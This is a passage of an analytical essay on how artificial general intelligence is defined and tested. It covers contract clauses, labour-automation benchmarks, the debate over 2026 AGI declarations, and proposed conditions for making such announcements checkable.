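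The $100 billion figure came from a limit on investors' returns and has little to do with intelligence. A company could make that much by selling advertising, and might make nothing from a generally intelligent system if it gave the system away. The condition was also less precise than it looked, because it concerned the ability to generate profits, and OpenAI could have argued that a system had this ability before it had earned the money.

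In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI tried a different solution, in which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though the research rights would expire in 2030 anyway. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies had named neither the panel's members nor its criteria. The panel would have helped with the conflict of interest, since OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. But its members would still have had to decide what "most" and "outperform" meant.

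The companies dropped the arrangement six months later. Under the amended agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) confirmed the end of the AGI clause and quoted a person familiar with Microsoft's position: "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." According to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), there is no longer a panel, and OpenAI has no duty to announce AGI. So Brockman's mention of "the AGI era" that September no longer put Microsoft's rights at risk.

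### Freelance projects

Researchers have had more success measuring particular kinds of work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork who had already done them for clients. The projects include designing a ring, animating an advertisement and drawing a floor plan. Each has the client's brief, the files needed for the work and the professional's finished product. The professionals took an average of 28.9 hours per project and charged an average of $633, though half of the projects cost $200 or less.

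An AI agent receives the brief and files and does the whole project. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether it is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. Common failures included amateurish drawings and corrupt files, and one video lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, and in November Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for that model. GPT-6 Astra, which had come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, scored 20.8%.

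Part of the increase came from better test conditions. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original spending limit as $30 per project. By July the limit was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for other models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The agents also had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their work. The latest jump probably came more from the model, since Fable 5.1 scored only 17.9% in the same table as Fable 5.2.

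A score of 100% would be an unreasonable standard for matching people. If two equally skilled freelancers did the same project, each would be as likely as the other to do it better. Counting ties, either one's work would be at least as good as the other's at least half the time. A system as good as the freelancers should therefore score 50% or more, and Fable 5.2 is still below that. (The true figure for an equal could be lower, because freelancers may have chosen their best work to sell to the researchers.)

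Whether we count projects or dollars also changes which model did better at economically valuable work. In 2025 Grok 4 completed five projects worth $858 in total, while GPT-5 completed four worth $1,180.

Judging the work requires considerable skill too. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. An evaluator had to open the model to notice this. An AI judge tried by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%.

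### Office work compared with experts' work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built OpenAI's *GDPval* from the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US output. From each sector they chose the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages, and ended up with 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

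Other experts in the same occupation compared the results for 220 of these tasks without being told which came from a machine. The best model in October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, produced work at least as good as the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. The judges may sometimes have recognised the machine's work, since OpenAI's models often used long dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

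That same month, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5%. Both tests measure economically valuable work and count ties in the machine's favour, so the difference must come mainly from the work they include. The Remote Labor Index has longer projects than GDPval and much more design, video and 3D modelling. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and gives the model all the context it needs in one precise request. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context, and employees often have to ask for the context they need.

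More recent GDPval results mostly compare models with one another. On GDPval-AA, a variant run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5 had a rating of 1,932 in June 2026 and Opus 4.8 had 1,890, according to Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5*. A 42-point lead on the Elo scale means Fable 5 should win about 56% of direct comparisons. The ratings don't measure how often either model would match a professional.

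The research group Epoch AI tested AI models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capability, met its standard for an employee. One small organisation's tasks are weak evidence about the whole economy, but they require local knowledge that self-contained tasks leave out.

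### Ability, adoption and price

These tests have a clear advantage over imitation games and coloured grids because they measure something that matters directly to workers and employers. But neither test covers all of the Charter's definition. The Remote Labor Index excludes teamwork and any project that requires talking to the client, and covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues accept that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people at the excluded work.

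Measuring how much work AI does in the economy would solve the problem of coverage, but adoption depends on law and cost as well as ability. A hospital may be legally required to have a doctor sign a diagnosis that a machine made more accurately. A company may replace its call-centre staff with a worse system because it is cheap. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity and computers took decades to spread through the economy, so they test ability directly. Defining AGI by adoption could therefore delay its recognition by many years.

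Whether a system makes economic sense to use also depends on what it costs. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every project in July, its 15.8% success rate would have brought the cost of each success to about $950, because the client would also have paid for the failures. The average freelancer charged $633. The real cost per success was lower than $950, since many projects did not use the whole budget, but someone would also have had to check which results were usable.

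These definitions differ most over physical work. A system that did all knowledge work better than people but could not do physical work would fail Nilsson's test. It would be AGI under Fortune's wording, which mentions only cognitive tasks, and it is unclear whether it would qualify under the Charter's. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, Anthropic valued the world's knowledge work at about $40 trillion in 2025. That is about a third of world output, but a larger share of workers' pay worldwide, because output also includes profits and rents.

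## Whether the arrival of AGI can be recognised

OpenAI has had a written definition of AGI since 2018, but Greg Brockman did not apply it when the company launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra qualified, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* noted that OpenAI's launch materials made no such formal claim.

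Brockman had told Stratechery, in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, that he admired Turing for replacing a vague question about intelligence with an operational definition. He offered none for AGI, which he called a "blurry thing". He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought that Astra, the model before it or the one after it would cross most people's threshold. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* reports that he also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". It adds that OpenAI published many test results at the launch but none from GDPval, its own test of office work, which comes closest to the Charter's definition of AGI.

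Three days later, Jensen Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the same day. Huang's September post stated no test, so critics had nothing to check. His earlier claim, in March, could be checked because he was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had asked whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it to be worth $1 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Huang replied that AGI had already been achieved and, as TechSpot recalls, cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. This did not meet Fridman's test, since a popular agent is not a billion-dollar company that an agent has built.

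### Astra and the tests that researchers had proposed

A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed since 1950. It found no empirical test of AGI that the field generally accepts.

For both Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the review cites evidence from earlier GPT models, not from Astra. A machine passes the Lovelace Test if it creates something that its designers cannot explain from its design. That test made sense for programs that people wrote line by line. But nobody can trace even an ordinary paragraph back through the billions of parameters of a large neural network, so a language model might pass with almost anything it writes.

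Several of the other tests need a body. In the coffee test, a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* says people often attribute this test to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Nilsson's employment test includes cleaning and roofing. The closest evidence comes from a November benchmark in which nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot. They had five practice runs at each of ten tasks. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1 out of 100 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71.0. All nine models steered the robot through a warehouse without a mistake, but none got any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed only five dishes.

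Part of the difficulty may lie in the harness, the software between the model and the robot. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, better controls raised Astra's success at standing three bottles upright from 5 out of 10 attempts to 10 out of 10, so the harness matters for physical tasks too.

The Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, would test agents of any speed or level of intelligence in new, computer-generated interactive environments. The most similar test Astra has taken is ARC-AGI-3, on which it got a near-perfect score using its provider's memory features.

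Astra scored lower on practical work than on mathematics. OpenAI reported that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks in Agents' Last Exam, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a whole workflow. These percentages do not show how Astra compares with people, because they come without human scores on the same tasks.

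The review also includes ten tasks that Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage chose for a bet. They agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that Marcus estimated Astra might manage one or two.

The AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what another has done. OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came from a more capable internal model, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. A company with several strong models could otherwise claim AGI by combining their best results, even if no single model could achieve them all. Overall, the review concludes that Astra has strong results on several proposed components of general intelligence, but that nobody has tested it directly on others.

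### The argument that human-level intelligence is already here

In February 2026, seven months before the launch, the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks, the machine-learning theorist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that language models already have human-level intelligence. (A different Bergen ran the San Diego Turing tests.) Their case was much more careful than Brockman's or Huang's. They started from a common informal definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and refined it by considering real and imaginary cases, including Einstein and aliens.

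Chen and colleagues base their case on accumulated evidence. A sceptic can explain away any single success, for example by suggesting that the model had seen the examination questions, but then needs separate explanations for the working software, the new proof and the sensible advice about a lease. Eventually it is simpler to suppose that the system has a general ability, which is also how we judge strangers. Chen and colleagues add that it would be unfair to require a system to match a number theorist in number theory and a physicist in physics, because no person has both skills.

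Agüera y Arcas told Musser that such an ability might have appeared because predicting text requires extensive knowledge of the world. Language may so be an "AGI-complete" task, he suggested, meaning that a system that masters it can go on to master all the others. People are different, since some who lose their language through brain damage can still play chess and do mathematics.

Philosophers debated the *Nature* article in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* on the blog Leiter Reports. One contributor objected that a lookup table like Block's could meet the article's definition, just as it could pass the Turing test. This objection barely weakens the argument from evidence, since no such table could fit in the universe.

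The same contributor made a better point about how much weight the evidence deserves. Shoppers can safely identify fruit at a glance, but a glance would no longer be enough if they learned that many people had been working hard to make objects that merely look like fruit. Developers train language models to reproduce human writing, so fluent writing is weaker evidence of thought in a model than in a person. This is a strong reason to discount friendly conversation and claims to have feelings, but a weak reason to discount a program that runs or a proof that a computer has checked, because looking right is not enough to pass those tests.

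Another contributor thought the bar was too low, because the models have far more data, memory and energy than any person. On this view, we should compare machines and people with the same resources. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, similarly told Musser that a truly intelligent system should learn more from much less reading. Such a comparison would be a good measure of efficiency, but it wouldn't show whether the machine can do the work.

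A third objection is that language models miss knowledge that skilled people don't write down. According to the discussion, legal scholars have found that the models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The models learn from written judgments, which leave out many of the reasons that influence real decisions. If this is right, the models should fall short in similar ways wherever skilled people rely on unwritten knowledge.

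Such gaps would not necessarily refute Chen and colleagues, because "a human" in their definition could mean one ordinary person or all the specialists together. An ordinary adult would fail almost every project in the Remote Labor Index because they have never learned to model a ring in 3D or animate an advertisement. Today's models exceed one person's range in most subjects but fall well short of what people can do collectively. The definition also says "almost all" without giving a number, so people who accept it could still disagree about a particular model.

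### Claims that no evidence could change

In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro argues that some people who deny machine intelligence no longer let evidence change their minds. Someone caught in the trap starts out convinced that a certain kind of being cannot have an ability. The being then behaves in a way that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else. The person reinterprets the behaviour as imitation or pattern-matching, and so keeps the original conviction.

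Gilestro, who studies insect brains at Imperial College London, has seen the same reaction to research on bees. In one experiment, bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for sugar water. When tested alone, they rolled the nearest ball instead of the more distant one the other bee had used, so they were not simply copying. Gilestro reports that critics still attribute such findings to reflexes and simple rules.

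To detect the trap, Gilestro asks sceptics to imagine that language models keep improving until they match or exceed human experts, and to say what result would make them concede that this is no longer mimicry. The answer has to meet three conditions:

- It must be operational, so that someone could run the test and measure the outcome. "Genuine understanding" does not qualify.
- It must be consistent, so that the same result would count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal.
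- The sceptic must state it in advance and accept the verdict if the machine succeeds.

Gilestro still accepts that a specific objection about training data or how a system works can be valid, and that someone can consider a system intelligent while doubting that it has goals of its own. The contributor who compared models to imitation fruit avoids the trap if they only give a machine's performance less weight because of its origin, but not if they think no performance could ever outweigh that origin.

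The September declarations have the same fault in reverse. In his statements, Brockman did not say what Astra would have had to fail for him to conclude that AGI had not arrived. He allowed that the threshold might lie one model earlier or later, so a failure by Astra would hardly have mattered. Huang's post is no better. Marcus complained that it contained "no evidence and no definitions", in a reply quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

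Marcus fixed his own ten tasks and the pass mark in advance, which meets one of Gilestro's conditions. But the list includes writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel. Hardly anyone can do either, so the list does not treat people and machines consistently. Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus also helped write the ten-ability definition based on an educated adult.

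Toby Walsh promised in Information Age to eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. The bet is easy to understand, but it is hard for Walsh to lose because somebody would have to test Astra on everything that an eight-year-old can do. He could fix this by choosing 100 of those tasks beforehand.

Changes to the definition of AGI have also made it easier to meet. AGI originally meant a machine that could do any human task, including making coffee or fixing a car. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* explains that most of the field adopted narrower definitions when robotics fell behind computing. Any complaint that critics keep adding requirements should therefore also account for the ones that supporters have dropped.

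Showing that a system is AGI takes more evidence than showing that it isn't, because the claim that it can do nearly everything a person can covers thousands of abilities. A few serious failures can refute that claim even after the system has succeeded at a hundred of them. Sceptics can therefore reasonably keep looking for failures after each success. They go wrong only if they refuse to say beforehand which failures would matter, or how many.

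### The uneven record of late 2026

In November 2026 Claude, guided by the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. That month Anthropic also reported the best result so far on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects, but Claude Fable 5.2 still failed nearly 59% of them.

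A great mathematician might also be unable to draw a floor plan, but could probably learn to in a few weeks of lessons, which we cannot assume of a model. The proof and the freelance projects are weak evidence about each other, because the proof shows how high a system's ability can reach in a subject where a computer can check every step, while the projects show how often a system can produce what a client wanted, which no program can check.

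 Each verdict below applies to the best systems available in early December 2026.

| Definition or test | Is it AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's game, with short chats and ordinary judges | Yes | GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 when it played a persona |
| Agüera y Arcas: generality through language | Yes | He counts even the first large language models |
| Morris and colleagues: Emerging AGI | Yes | They put ChatGPT at this level in 2023 |
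| Chen and colleagues: almost all human cognitive tasks | Yes, in their view | The evidence is broad, but "almost all" has no number |
| Morris and colleagues: Competent AGI | Undecided | They did not say what share of tasks a system must master |
| ARC Prize: any human skill, learned as efficiently | Undecided | The best models master the games, which cover few human skills |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: ten abilities | Undecided | GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100, and they list no newer model |
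| Burnell and colleagues: ten faculties | Undecided | Several faculties lacked good tests when they proposed the list |
| Legg and Hutter: universal intelligence | Undecided | Nobody can calculate the score, and it has no threshold |
| Generalized Turing Test | No verdict possible | It compares two systems and does not say when either is general |
| OpenAI's Charter: most economically valuable work | No, on present evidence | The best agent fails most freelance projects |
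| Nilsson: the jobs people do for pay | No | The models cannot yet do many manual jobs |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | No, in Marcus's view | He credited Astra with one or two |
| Yampolskiy: anything that any agent can learn | No | No existing system comes close |

Some of these disagreements, such as the one between Agüera y Arcas and Nilsson, are only about words, but new evidence could settle several of the undecided cases. For example, someone could give Fable 5.2 the tests for the ten abilities next month and publish the score.

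### Whether the label matters

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AGI is not a milestone. They contrast it with the first nuclear weapon, whose explosion was unmistakable and changed world politics at once. No particular level of ability marks the arrival of AGI, they argue, and its economic effects will take decades because companies have to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise their work. People care about AGI because of these effects, but a definition has to describe the system itself, and a system's properties do not determine what society will do with it. We could therefore identify a system as AGI only in retrospect, if at all.

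Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported that the stock market did not react to Huang's post. This fits the view but is weak evidence for it, because investors may have disbelieved him, or may have expected the news and bought their shares earlier.

The argument is less convincing about risk, because a dangerous ability can do harm before the economy has adopted it. Astra was the first model to reach the "critical" level of cybersecurity ability in OpenAI's safety framework, so it may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release to do more safety testing and limited the strongest capabilities to a small group. The threshold therefore changed the company's behaviour within weeks. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that it concerned one ability and that nobody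 needed the word AGI to act on it. That seems right and supports their view of the label, but the case also shows that some thresholds matter as soon as a system crosses them.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should give up AGI as a goal. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. These include the problem that people seem to agree on a goal because they share a word for it. Vague goals lead to claims that no experiment could refute. Definitions that look purely technical hide choices about what society should value, and definitions based on economic value reflect commercial incentives more than scientific merit. "General" has at least eight meanings in machine learning, and researchers can use the word to put off deciding what a system is for. They recommend many specific goals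 instead, chosen with help from more disciplines and communities.

Disagreement about a word is not enough reason to abandon it, and critics who advise researchers to drop AGI as a goal accept this. People also disagree about privacy and fairness, and the disagreement can be useful because it exposes conflicting values. The critics' stronger point is that a goal has to guide work, and an engineer told to "build AGI" would not know whether to improve a model's memory or its mathematics. But even if every researcher took their advice, executives could still announce that AGI had arrived, and the public would still want to know whether to believe them.

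The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares approaching AGI to driving towards a region with vague boundaries. A driver leaving Edinburgh for the Scottish Highlands does not need to know where the Highlands begin, since every reasonable boundary lies in the same direction. The exact line matters only when the driver is near it, for instance if the car's insurance stops there. In 2019, no AI system counted as AGI under nearly every definition. The table shows that this is no longer true, so by Irving's comparison we are now close enough for the boundaries to matter.

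Criteria for AGI matter most to people who have attached a consequence to one of them. Microsoft and OpenAI did so in their contract until April 2026. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first. Nobody could hold OpenAI to that promise without a way to tell that a rival was close.

### What would make an announcement checkable

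For outsiders to be able to check a claim that AGI has arrived, the company making it would have to define AGI before seeing the results. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues distinguish exploratory research, which looks for interesting patterns, from confirmatory research, which tests an existing hypothesis. Choosing a definition after seeing a model's scores presents exploratory research as confirmatory. With 14 definitions to choose from, both a company and its critics could nearly always find one that supported their own view of whether the model was AGI.

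Suppose a company commits to defining AGI as a system whose work is at least as good as an experienced professional's in at least half of all comparisons, in at least 80 of 100 named occupations. The company would also have to decide how many projects to set in each occupation. With 25 projects, a system that truly matches or beats professionals only 40% of the time in an occupation would still have about a 15% chance of reaching the required 13. With 100 projects, its chance of reaching 50 would be only about 3%. Setting 100 projects in all 100 occupations would require 10,000 projects. At the Remote Labor Index's average price of $633, the human work would cost about $6.3 million, which a company that trains models on 100,000 chips can afford.

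The announcement must also specify one system, including its harness, its spending limit and any help from people. If the company tried five equally good versions of a 40% system and reported only the best, the chance of reaching 13 out of 25 in a given occupation would rise from 15% to about 57%, assuming the five results were independent.

The tasks have to be new, and somebody without a stake in the result should choose them. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* gives an example of how much the choice can matter. Astra briefly led RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated robot tasks. Astra did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack. A couple more tasks requiring precise movements could have put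 another model first.

People should attempt the same tasks as the system, with the same tools and time limits. Anyone announcing AGI should report who these people were, because the system's rank depends on the comparison group. The human results also help identify faulty tasks, since a project that no professional can complete from the brief provides little evidence about the system's ability.

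The judges should be independent of the company, should not know which work came from a machine, and should have enough time to inspect the work closely. Nvidia sells the chips that trained Astra, and OpenAI sells Astra, so neither is well placed to judge.

ARC Prize's evaluation of Astra came closer to meeting these conditions than anything else published in September. The foundation had published its definition and scoring rule six months earlier. It named the model, reported the scores and costs under both harnesses, used unfamiliar games, compared Astra with people and ran the tests itself. ARC Prize acknowledged that the evaluation lacked breadth.
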